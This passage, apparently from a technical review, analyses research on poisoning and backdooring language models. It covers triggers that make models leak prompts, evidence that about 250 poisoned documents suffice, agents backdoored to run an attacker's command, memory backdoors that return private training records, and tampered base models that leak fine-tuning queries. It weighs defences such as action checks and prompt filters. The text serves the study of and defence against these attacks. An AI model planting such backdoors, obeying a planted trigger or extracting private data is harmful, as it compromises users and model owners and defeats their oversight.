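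The model learns a rule for copying, which works even on text it has never seen. Unlike extraction, this attack reveals only the contents of the current prompt and nothing from the training data. It also requires little new ability, since language models copy text well without any poisoning.

Zhang and colleagues measured leakage as

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence of prompt and reply}}{\text{length of the prompt}}$$

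The longest common subsequence is the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It measures copying well but is only a rough guide to how much damage a leak does. Suppose the prompt is "The refund code for this week is heron", and count words instead of tokens. The reply "The code is heron" shares four of the prompt's eight words, so it scores only 50% even though it reveals the secret. The reply "The refund code for this week is confidential" scores 88% without revealing anything important.

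Zhang and colleagues let the attacker try up to ten times on each prompt and kept the highest score. They compared the trigger with giving clean models a hand-written request for the prompt. The trigger was slightly less effective than the request in the 604-million-parameter model but more effective in the larger ones, and its advantage grew with repeated attempts. The prompts came from a public collection of instructions, and the models had to repeat the user's own message. The experiment therefore shows that the copying rule survives post-training, but it doesn't show how often the rule would expose a developer's hidden instructions.

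Filters would also have trouble with these documents. A perplexity filter may catch random characters, but a chat in which the assistant repeats a question is ordinary English.

### A constant number of documents

At a fixed poisoning rate, such as 0.1%, the amount of poisoned text grows with the corpus. Developers who want the best model for a given amount of computing power use roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal after the model in the 2022 study that proposed it. At that ratio, a model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million. If attackers always needed a fixed percentage, larger models would be harder to poison.

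Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the model and the corpus grew. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters at the Chinchilla-optimal ratio of data to parameters, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. They trained each of these eight combinations of model and corpus with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds per setting, for a total of 72 models.

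The attack again trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, yet the trigger affected both to a similar degree.

The arithmetic shows how little text this is. Souly and colleagues report that the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens:

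$$13 \times 10^9 \times 20 = 260 \times 10^9 \text{ tokens}$$

$$260 \times 10^9 \times 0.0000016 = 416{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

$$416{,}000 \div 250 \approx 1{,}660 \text{ tokens per document}$$

The paper reports an average of 1,680 tokens per document, or 420,000 in all. The small difference comes from rounding the percentage. The same 420,000 tokens make up a larger share of a smaller corpus.

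| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the output, averaged over 300 prompts. An increase above 50 meant visibly broken text, and the models trained on 250 or 500 poisoned documents all exceeded 200 by the end of training. This is strong evidence that the trigger worked, but an average increase doesn't show what share of prompts the trigger affected.

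These numbers fit the earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, in which the gibberish trigger clearly survived at 0.001% of their 100 billion tokens (1 million tokens) but not at 0.0001% (100,000). Souly and colleagues succeeded with 420,000 tokens and failed with about 168,000. Both results put the threshold for gibberish in the hundreds of thousands of tokens, although the studies used different documents and only Zhang and colleagues tested the trigger after post-training.

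Extra clean data offers so little protection probably because it doesn't change the weight on the trigger, as in the heliotrope toy example. Real networks share weights between features, so training on clean data does weaken a backdoor, but much more slowly than if the data contradicted it.

### Testing the count in other settings

Souly and colleagues repeated the comparison with a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German, because a trigger for gibberish might be a special case. They continued pre-training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, using poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, however much clean data came between them. Starting from an early, middle or late checkpoint also made little difference.

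The model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when many of them fell into the same training batch. Each batch changes the weights only once, and Souly and colleagues suspect that a backdoor needs a certain number of separate changes. Poisoned documents scattered at random through a web corpus would rarely share a batch, so this effect gives defenders little help.

The same pattern held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned pairs required. They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant the switch to German in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Between 50 and 90 poisoned pairs gave an attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5–9% of the smallest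 dataset and 0.05–0.09% of the largest.

For the Llama experiments, they fitted a formula to the attack success rate (ASR), where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* the number of poisoned pairs:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

For an 80% success rate, this formula gives about 30 poisoned pairs when *n* is 1,000 and about 34 when it is 100,000, so an attacker needs only about four more examples for a hundredfold increase in data. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas fit their data similarly well, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the direct comparisons also show that the number needed depends only weakly on dataset size.

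The number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as the amount of clean data changes, but it varies with other training settings. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 1,000 examples, the number needed to pass 80% ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Neither 250 nor any other figure from these experiments is a general safety threshold.

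The fine-tuned models also did worse than the original on a set of easy science questions. The original Llama scored 95%, a poisoned version 75%, and a version fine-tuned without any poison 50%, so the trigger didn't cause the drop. Souly and colleagues attribute part of it to fine-tuning data that contained no multiple-choice questions. An owner might notice the decline but would have no reason to connect it with a backdoor.

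The main experiment's 250-document result also has limits. The models never went through post-training, and the planted behaviour, gibberish, is about the simplest an attacker could want. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*, Anthropic describes the vulnerability as narrow and low-risk, and considers it unclear whether similar methods could plant something more serious. An attacker must also get the documents into the training data.

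### A command planted in an agent

Two years after the first pre-training study, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more serious behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They tested whether poisoned web text could make an agent, a model that takes actions such as running commands on a user's computer, run a command chosen by an attacker. They trained models with the Qwen3 design from scratch at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They then turned the models into agents with clean data, using fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks with checkable answers.

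The planted command was always the same, so the model could store it as a fixed string. The model also had to carry out the command as an action, in a format that none of the poisoned documents used.

Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which might appear in a user's request without the attacker's help. The file-path trigger worked about as well on new paths as on those in the poisoned documents (92.0% and 92.2% success in the largest model after fine-tuning), so the model had evidently learned the pattern that the paths shared.

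They also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some were sample conversations in which the assistant answered the trigger with the command, much like the chats that Zhang and colleagues planted. Others were ordinary technical prose that stated as fact that the trigger and command were connected. At 4 billion parameters, the technical prose succeeded 92.7% of the time for the file paths, compared with 3.2% for the sample conversations. For the rare string, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%.

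Hu and colleagues think that clean conversations in post-training easily overwrite a habit of replying in a certain way, but don't correct a false fact that the model can act on later. They didn't test this explanation directly, and the factual statements also came in a wider range of styles, which may account for part of the gap. Either way, a filter that searched for fake conversations would miss the factual statements, which were the more effective poison.

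### What the 92% success rate counts

Hu and colleagues gave each prompt to the model 32 times, and the figure of about 92% is the share of prompts for which the command appeared in at least one reply. The share of single replies that contained the command was much lower.

| Trigger | Parameters | At least one of 32 replies | Single reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
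| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues justify the more generous count by pointing out that a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. For a single encounter, the right figure for the largest model is about 51%, which is still alarming for a backdoor that survived three stages of clean training.

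The two columns also show how the successes are distributed. If each reply has the same probability *p* of containing the command, the chance of at least one success in 32 replies is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{32}$$

For the rare string in the largest model, *p* is 1.8% and the formula gives 44%, but the measured figure was 10.5%. The successes must therefore be concentrated in a small share of the prompts. On most prompts the trigger never worked in 32 attempts, and on the rest it worked about one time in six. So the count doesn't quite match its justification. An attacker whose trigger appeared in 32 different requests would have a better chance than one who repeated a single request 32 times, because at least one of the different requests might be susceptible.

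The large gap between the two triggers should also be treated with some caution, because the comparison mixes the effect of the trigger with the effect of the task. Hu and colleagues tested the file paths in requests to set up software or machines, where the planted command fits in naturally. They tested the rare string in unrelated tasks, after removing any that resembled setup requests. Results also varied widely between training runs that differed only in the random seed. For the file paths in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the three runs' scores ranged from 24% to 84%.

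The poisoned agents very rarely issued the command without the trigger. After post-training, they never did so on a standard set of 300 shell requests, and they did so in at most 0.06% of replies on the rare-string tasks with the string removed. Clean models never issued it. These controls don't include setup requests with another company's name in the path, which would be the closest near misses for the file-path trigger. Tests of general ability didn't reveal the poisoning either, as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

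### Poison count against poisoning rate

Souly and colleagues concluded that the same number of documents works at every model size. Hu and colleagues concluded that larger models are more vulnerable. These findings sound incompatible, but the experiments varied different things. If *N* is the number of poisoned documents, *L* their average length in tokens and *D* the number of tokens in the corpus, the poisoning rate is

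$$r = \frac{N L}{D}$$

Souly and colleagues kept *N* fixed and let *D* grow with the model, so the poisoning rate fell. Zhang and colleagues trained every model size on 100 billion tokens, as did Hu and colleagues. With *D* fixed, a constant rate of 0.1% gives the same amount of poison at every size, so every comparison in the table below holds that amount constant.

| Planted behaviour | Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned tokens | Effect of greater size |
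|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, 250 documents | 600 million to 13 billion | 12 to 260 billion | 420,000 | Little change |
| Copying the prompt, 0.1% | 604 million to 7 billion | 100 billion | 100 million | Leakage rises |
| Command after a file path, 0.1% | 0.6 to 4 billion | 100 billion | 100 million | Success rises from 13.1% to 92.7% |
| Command after a rare string, 50,000 documents | 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion | 15, 40 and 100 billion | 10 million | Success is 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% |

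Souly and colleagues suggest that the findings could be reconciled if larger models learn more from each poisoned document, which may make up for the dilution caused by their larger corpora. A simpler explanation is that models learn to produce gibberish so easily that 250 documents are enough at any size, so larger models can't do much better. The runs with half and double the usual data favour this second explanation. For a model of fixed size, a fourfold difference in clean data changed little, so dilution had little effect for greater size to offset.

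The last row of the table comes closest to testing the constant-number claim on a harder behaviour, but it supports neither conclusion. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the middle model was far more vulnerable than both the smaller and the larger one. It also scored higher than all three models of the same size that Hu and colleagues trained with about ten times as many poisoned documents, whose results ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%. Each entry in that row comes from a single run, and results vary too much between seeds to infer a trend reliably.

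With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was zero in every model that Hu and colleagues tested. Their documents were short, about 200 tokens each, so a fair comparison with Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment needs more of them. With 2,500 documents, the total was about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues used, but the success rate was still at most 0.1% in the smaller models. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 1.4% with the rare string, or about 7 successes in 10,000 single replies. Planting a command that survives post-training evidently takes far more poison than planting gibberish in a base model.

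*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) offers evidence against a general rule that larger models are more vulnerable. It studied poisoned public discussions that favour one named entity over another. The effect on base models was roughly the same at all sizes. After instruction fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The experiment used no trigger, so ordinary training could act on the preference directly. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect of size only for copying the prompt.

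The poisoning rate matters more when the question is how much poison harms a model in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how the perplexity of clean text rises as the poisoning rate *ε* increases. They found an approximate power law,

$$\frac{\text{perplexity of poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of clean model}} - 1 \approx C \varepsilon^{a}$$

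where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and the stage of training. They used larger shares of poison than the backdoor studies, because general damage is hard to detect at very low rates. A few hundred documents can thus plant a trigger without leaving a noticeable mark on overall quality.

### What clean training removes

Several of these backdoors survived post-training almost intact. In the largest of Hu and colleagues' agents, the success rate for file paths was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before any post-training, the average was 30.2%, and one of the three models scored 1.3%. The base models hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. The backdoor appeared once fine-tuning taught them that format, so a test of the base model alone could easily have missed it.

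By contrast, the attack success rate for Souly and colleagues' switch to German fell almost to zero when they fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 such examples brought it below 30%. None of the examples contained the trigger.

This training directly countered the planted behaviour by teaching the model not to answer in German. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, which may help to explain why the corresponding backdoor didn't persist in Zhang and colleagues' models. They have no similar reason to train against gibberish, copying a prompt or running one particular command. This explanation is incomplete, because the safety training in *Sleeper Agents* penalised insecure code and still left the backdoor in the largest models.

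Further training on unrelated clean data weakens a backdoor more slowly. When Souly and colleagues continued pre-training their poisoned Pythia models without poison, the attack success rate declined gradually, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. In one experiment, clean training also made the backdoor more precise. The model at first responded to some phrases that resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped doing so while still responding to the trigger itself. Poison early in training could therefore be harder to discover than poison at the end, because the model has more time to lose its false triggers.

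In fine-tuning, the effect of the poison depended on when the model saw it. When all the poisoned pairs came at the beginning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero. With only 10,000 examples in total, 20 poisoned pairs at the beginning left a working backdoor, but 20 at the end failed to create one. The clean examples seem to have made the model harder to poison without fully undoing what it had already learned, though Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

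Hu and colleagues doubt that filtering will be enough to protect agents, because a filter would have to catch nearly all the poison, and factual prose about ordinary file paths contains little that a filter could detect. They recommend checking actions before the agent carries them out. An operator can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it as few permissions as possible, and require a person to confirm risky commands. These measures work without knowing the trigger. They suit a planted command better than a planted sentence, because the command does no harm until the agent runs it.

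Nobody has shown that a frontier model is vulnerable in this way. Hu and colleagues' largest model is tiny by current standards, and developers now often add a stage of high-quality data between pre-training and post-training, which none of these experiments included. Hu and colleagues also did not plant commands that adapt to the computer the agent is running on, which would require the model to learn a policy instead of a fixed string.

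### Poisoned models as a research resource

Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs to learn when such attacks work and last. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind in *Gaperon*, planting triggers that make the models switch languages. They trained the models on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, many times more than the other studies used. The UK AI Security Institute supplied the data for the French and German triggers.

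Each trigger had 25,600 poisoned examples, and the models saw each example only once. On 1,000 new web documents, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 99.3% of the time in the 24-billion-parameter model. The German trigger was slightly weaker at every model size. So a backdoor can form at a realistic scale of pre-training even when no document is repeated. The experiment doesn't establish the minimum number of poisoned documents needed, since it used about 100 times as many as the smallest successful gibberish attack. It also doesn't test whether the backdoor survives post-training.

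The Gaperon models are useful mainly because so much about them is public. Researchers know the triggers, the planted behaviour and the number of poisoned examples, so they can check whether a proposed detector finds what was planted. When they study a suspicious commercial model, they don't know whether it contains a backdoor, so if a search finds nothing, they can't tell whether the model is clean or the search failed.

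## A model trained to return its training records on request: the memory backdoor

A memory backdoor makes a model return training records that the attacker has never seen, whereas in the backdoors described so far, the attacker wrote the planted response or chose the rule behind it. In *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*, Luzon, Amit and colleagues (2024) trained models to store records from the model owner's private training data and return each one in response to its own trigger. Someone who can only send prompts can then collect the records one at a time. They worked mostly with image models and ran a shorter test on a language model.

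### A lookup table behind an ordinary interface

The attack relies on an index, a numbered list of the stored records. A function *G* turns each number *i* into a different trigger, and training teaches the model to answer that trigger with record *dᵢ*:

$$f_\theta(G(i)) = d_i' \approx d_i \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in the index}$$

Here *f* is the model, *θ* its weights, and *dᵢ′* the copy it returns. In the language-model test, every trigger was the same phrase followed by a short, random-looking code. The phrase activates the backdoor and the code selects the record. Because the attacker chose *G*, they can work out the trigger for any number without taking a list from the victim's computers.

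The response depends only on the number *i*, so the model has no general rule to learn and must store many strings without mixing them up.

With a memory backdoor, one query should return one complete record. In ordinary extraction, the attacker has to guess which passages the model has memorised and whether a plausible telephone number is real or invented. An earlier poisoning attack by Tramèr and colleagues still needs many queries to recover a few characters.

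The evidence that the returned records are authentic comes mainly from the image models. Luzon and colleagues found that numbers outside the index produced noise instead of new pictures, so an attacker can count upwards until the output turns to noise, though they concede that this is not an absolute guarantee. They report no similar test for the language model, where failures would be harder to spot because the model can write fluent text in place of a record it never stored.

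The basic idea predates today's language models. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, tampered with the training of classifiers so that they memorised extra inputs whose labels encoded the private data. A classifier that sorts faces into two groups reveals only one bit per query. Song and colleagues encoded each photograph as 2,500 pixels of 4 bits, so recovering one took 10,000 queries. They recovered 17 photographs from 170,000 memorised inputs. They also recovered between 14 and 79 documents from text classifiers, but only the first 100 words of each. A language model avoids this limit because a single reply can contain a whole record.

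### Who could plant one

Luzon and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter the dataset, tamper with the training code or work inside the organisation that trains the model. The attacker can't export the data directly, change the model's architecture or noticeably harm its performance. After deployment, the attacker needs only black-box access to the model.

The language-model test used tampered training code that added 30% poisoned samples to every batch, roughly 300 times the 0.1% poisoning rate in most of Zhang and colleagues' pre-training runs. The attack also requires pairing each trigger with a private record. Code running inside the training process can read those records and make the pairs, but someone publishing a web page has no access to them.

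Luzon and colleagues say poisoning the fine-tuning dataset would achieve the same result. This is plausible for an insider who can read and edit the dataset, but an outside contributor could plant only records they already had. Tampered code also avoids deduplication, the removal of repeated passages from a dataset before training, because the repeated copies don't exist until training starts.

In the version presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, Luzon and colleagues recast the attacker as the server in federated learning, where organisations train a shared model on their own machines and send the server model updates instead of data. A malicious server can distribute training code that makes a client's model memorise the client's records. The server can then recover those records from the client's update. It has more than black-box access because it receives the client's version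 of the model.

Luzon and colleagues report in their conference slides that the shared model's accuracy doesn't change. But the server leaves the targeted client's update out of the shared model, so this result is weak evidence of how well the infected model performs. In the abstract, they report a more relevant figure, a 3% loss of performance when the attack extracted a medical image dataset.

### How many records came back

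For the language-model test, Luzon and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5-large, an instruction-following model with 783 million parameters. They used two public datasets in place of private data, one with 120,000 programming tasks and the other with 50,000 general instructions and answers.

They scored the two kinds of record differently. For code, the OpenAI model GPT-4o compared each output with the original and gave a pass or fail. For general text, they turned the output and the original into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured the similarity between them. They counted a score above 0.5 as good and one above 0.9 as near perfect. Multiplying their success rates by the number of records planted gives these totals:

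| Records planted | Code records that passed | General records above 0.9 | General records above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 970 | 203 | 285 |
| 2,000 | 1,926 | 406 | 594 |
| 3,000 | 2,862 | 660 | 930 |
| 5,000 | 4,825 | 1,355 | 1,870 |
| 10,000 | 9,600 | Not tested | Not tested |

The success rate for code was between 95.4% and 97%, while the near-perfect rate for general text was between 20.3% and 27.1%. Even the lower rates would mean a serious breach if the records were medical notes. But at the 27.1% rate, an attacker who queried all 5,000 general records would get 1,355 outputs above the near-perfect threshold and 3,645 below it, and might not be able to tell which were which.

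The gap between code and general text arises partly because the two were tested differently. GPT-4o passed 31% of the clean model's ordinary answers to coding tasks, whereas only 2.5% of the clean model's answers to general instructions scored above 0.9, so the code test is much easier to pass without having memorised anything.

The general-text scores contain a clear sign of recall. Among outputs that scored above 0.5, about 70% of the triggered ones also scored above 0.9, compared with only 4–5% of ordinary answers. An ordinary answer often covers the right subject in different words, but the backdoor tended either to return a record almost intact or to miss it altogether.

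### What an AI judge can and cannot show

Luzon and colleagues describe the code that passed GPT-4o's check as functionally equivalent to the original. However, they asked GPT-4o only whether the two pieces of code were similar, and it did not run either one. A program with different variable names or a different password could have passed.

Whether this matters depends on what makes a record private. A program that does the same thing as the original reveals a company's secret method, but every character of a secret access key has to be right. Embeddings have the same weakness, since "take 5 mg daily" and "take 50 mg daily" would probably score as very similar.

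The judge's verdicts are better evidence that the information came from the model's weights. The trigger does not describe the task at all, so the model can't have worked out the answer from the prompt. Picking one record out of 10,000 takes only

$$\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3 \text{ bits}$$

Suppose a program has 100 tokens, and a model that had never seen it would give each correct token a probability of one quarter. Specifying the program then takes 200 bits. The trigger supplies at most about 13 of them, so an exact copy needs some 187 bits from memory. This reasoning follows Morris and colleagues, who measure how much of a text a model has memorised by how much shorter the text's description becomes when the model is available.

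The argument is weaker for common programs. One output that Luzon and colleagues present as a perfect recovery is a textbook function for calculating Fibonacci numbers, which a coding model could write without any backdoor. If the dataset contains many similar exercises, some outputs could match their records by luck. Comparing each output with other randomly chosen records would show how often this happens, but the paper reports neither this comparison nor the number of exact matches. Another of its examples, a long rhyming story about a kingdom, is much better evidence of verbatim recall, but it is only one record.

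The abstract of the conference version claims that the attack guarantees exact recovery. The 2024 results for general text don't support that.

In the closest follow-up on larger models, *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do measure exact matches. They report recovering over 98% of short secrets, such as access keys, character for character from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They criticise the memory backdoor for storing complete records blindly, with nothing to help the model memorise the rare random strings inside them. Their result shows that a larger model can store short secrets exactly, but they did not rerun the memory backdoor, so it leaves open how well such a model would store thousands of full records.

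### What the owner would notice

The backdoor slightly lowered the model's scores on ordinary coding tasks. The clean model passed 31% of them, and the backdoored models passed between 27.9% and 29.5%, a relative drop of 5–10%. Luzon and colleagues say the backdoor did not noticeably affect performance. That is fair for an owner who has only the backdoored model, but one who repeated the training with trusted code might see the difference.

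On general instructions, the share of ordinary answers scoring above 0.9 stayed about the same, at 1.9–2.5%. The share scoring above 0.5 rose from 49.6% in the clean model to between 52% and 64.1% in the backdoored ones. The extra training on stored answers may have helped, but the scores showed no clear relation to the number of records. Since each setting has only one reported score, the small decline in coding could also be partly due to chance.

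Luzon and colleagues report no false trigger rate for the language model, so it is unknown how often an ordinary user would receive somebody's stored record by accident.

### How much a model can store

Flan-T5-large probably had plenty of room for the planted records. At Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be

$$783 \times 10^6 \times 3.6 \approx 2.8 \times 10^9 \text{ bits}$$

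If each of 10,000 records had 1,000 characters, storing them uncompressed at 8 bits per character would take 80 million bits, less than 3% of that capacity. The estimate is rough because Morris and colleagues measured GPT-style models trained from scratch on random data, while Flan-T5 has a different design and had already learned a great deal. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a range of 2–4 bits per parameter from earlier work, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only 0.78 in a family of small transformers. Even at 0.78 bits per parameter, the model would have more than seven times the space required.

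Too little repetition doesn't explain the low recall of general text either. With 30% poisoned samples added to 50,000 examples, the model would have seen about 75,000 poisoned samples over five passes. It would have seen each record about 75 times when there were 1,000 records and about 15 times when there were 5,000. Yet the near-perfect rate was 20.3% with 1,000 records and rose to 27.1% with 5,000. Some records may have been easier to learn than others, or the difference may be chance.

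In their 2026 slides, Luzon and colleagues report that success falls as the attacker steals more records. The 2024 code results show only a slight drop, from 97% at 1,000 records to 96% at 10,000.

The limit is clearer in the image models. Most image classifiers can't output a complete picture, so each trigger retrieved one small patch and the attacker put the patches together. The table gives results for a vision transformer with 21.3 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of 50,000 small photographs. Structural similarity measures how closely a recovered image matches the original, where 1 is a perfect copy.

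| Images stored | Structural similarity | Accuracy on the ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.4% |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 61.9% |
| 5,000 | 0.92 | 62.2% |
| 12,000 | About 0.74 | About 61% |
| 15,000 | About 0.69 | About 61% |

The model lost almost ten percentage points of accuracy with the first 2,000 images and very little more after that, when adding images mainly made the copies worse. The number of parameters is not the only limit, since an older type of network with 17.2 million parameters reached a similarity of only 0.72 with 200 images. By contrast, a model that marks regions in brain scans stored its entire training set of about 3,000 images. Luzon and colleagues think such models are especially vulnerable because they already produce images as output.

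A model made to store too many records can also return convincing fakes. When Luzon and colleagues stored too many handwritten digits in a model, it began to return an average digit of the right class. As these outputs became less like the originals, another classifier recognised them more easily. A clean-looking output therefore does not prove that an attacker has recovered a genuine record.

For a larger language model, the nearest evidence comes from fingerprinting, in which a developer plants secret prompts and responses in a model to recognise copies of it. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) planted 24,576 such pairs in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters without a significant loss of ability. But each response was a single token chosen from three candidates, so it carried only about 1.6 bits, and all the responses together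 held less than 5 kilobytes. The experiment shows that a model can distinguish tens of thousands of triggers, but not whether it could return a full document for each.

### Filtering random-looking strings

Luzon and colleagues recommend protecting language models by scanning prompts for high-entropy strings that are not words and removing them before the prompt reaches the model. Eight characters picked at random from 26 letters and 10 digits have about 41 bits of entropy, whereas a word picked from a vocabulary of 50,000 has less than 16. Because a filter has no information about how a string was produced, it can instead estimate how unlikely the string would be in ordinary writing.

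Removing the code should work because it is the only part of the trigger that identifies a record. Models can respond to part of a trigger, so the phrase left after filtering might still make the model return some record, but the attacker could no longer choose which one or go through the records one by one.

Luzon and colleagues did not test this filter. Their detection results are for image models, where they tried one check on the input and one on the output. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the input check scored 100 on conspicuous triggers but only 55–59 on triggers hidden inside normal pictures. The output check scored at least 97 on both kinds, because a patch of an image looks nothing like a classifier's usual output. The output check wouldn't transfer easily to a language model, because the stored records are text, like the model's normal replies.

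They expect the prompt filter to have little effect on legitimate users. That may be true for general conversation, but programmers routinely paste in version identifiers, error codes and other strings that look random. The filter could therefore disrupt legitimate users most in coding assistants, where the attack had its highest success rate.

Luzon and colleagues also warn that less conspicuous triggers could get past the filter. The fingerprinting work supports this. Nasery and colleagues used ordinary English sentences as their secret prompts because a filter can easily remove random strings. But when they paired ordinary sentences with random one-token responses, the model's general ability dropped significantly beyond 256 pairs. Longer responses unrelated to the prompt did more damage. A private record is also unrelated to its trigger, so a filter that pushes attackers towards natural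 triggers might still limit how much they could store without the owner noticing.

The filter leaves the records in the model's weights, so anyone who queries an unfiltered copy can still retrieve them. In their slides, Luzon and colleagues also call for checks on the integrity of training code, which could stop the model from storing the records.

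## Base models that later reveal the data they are fine-tuned on

The memory backdoor works only if the attacker can reach the private records during training. The publisher of a base model can't, because a company that downloads the model fine-tunes it on its own machines. But Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, found that a dishonest publisher can still recover much of the company's data afterwards. (This is a different team from Zhang, Rando and colleagues, who poisoned pre-training data.)

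The publisher of a base model first trains it to repeat user messages from its training data when given a secret instruction, then releases it as an ordinary open model. A company fine-tunes the model on private conversations and puts the result online as a chatbot. With only black-box access, the publisher can then send the chatbot the secret instruction and get back messages from the company's data.

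The publisher also has to know which chatbots are built on its model. Companies often name their base model, but to identify chatbots when they don't, the publisher can plant a second backdoor that makes the model answer a trigger with a fixed nonsense reply. In tests on two fine-tuned models, this reply appeared in 99% and 81% of responses to the trigger, and models without the backdoor never produced it.

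The attack recovers queries, the user's side of each training conversation. Zhang and colleagues consider queries more sensitive than replies because they are hard to reconstruct, while anyone with a good set of questions can get answers from a strong model. Queries may also contain personal details that customers typed.

The publisher has never seen these queries, so it can't give each one its own trigger. It has to plant a general rule for repeating queries and rely on that rule carrying over to the company's fine-tuning data.

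### What the privacy backdoors of 2024 needed

Three papers from March and April 2024 had already shown that a tampered base model can endanger the privacy of the data used to fine-tune it. Two of them dealt with membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This can be harmful even if the attacker learns nothing else. For example, if all the training records come from patients with one disease, finding a person's record among them reveals that the person has the disease.

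A simple form of membership inference relies on the model's loss, which tends to be lower on text from the training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss averages 2.0 on records in the data and 2.3 on similar records outside it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. An attacker who sets the threshold halfway between the averages is right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. If a tampered base model widened the gap between the averages from 0.3 to 2.0, the same method would be right about 98% of the time.

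In *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) poisoned base models so that membership inference became much more precise. Their method worked on image models and on two kinds of language model. According to the survey of fine-tuning security by Li and colleagues, the attacker needs full access to the weights before release and only black-box access afterwards. The attacker must also already hold the record being tested, so the method can confirm that a known record was in the fine-tuning data but can't reveal an unknown one.

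In *PreCurious*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) increased the risk of both membership inference and extraction by altering how far the base model had progressed in memorising text and giving the victim a legitimate-looking fine-tuning configuration. They report that this undermined two supposed protections, differential privacy and fine-tuning only a small part of the model.

In another paper with the main title *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) tampered with the weights directly and reconstructed individual fine-tuning examples. They describe success as guaranteed. Zhang and colleagues argue that neither this method nor *PreCurious* would work through an ordinary chat window. The table includes their account of what each method requires.

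| Attack | What the attacker learns | What the attacker needs after release |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Whether a known record was in the data | Black-box access and the record |
| Liu and colleagues | Membership, and some of the text | A model that continues plain text; for strong results, extra data from the same task |
| Feng and Tramèr | Individual training examples | The ability to feed arbitrary numbers into the model's first layer and read that layer's output |
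| Zhang and colleagues | Users' queries | Black-box access through a chat window |

Wen and colleagues suggest that model developers publish checksums, short codes calculated from a file, which change if the file is altered. A checksum would expose a tampered copy of a well-known model, but it would not help against Zhang and colleagues' attack, in which the original publisher is the attacker and so the checksum matches.

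### Why the queries end up in the weights

A fine-tuning example consists of a query *x* and a reply *y*. If the training software computes the loss over both, the total is

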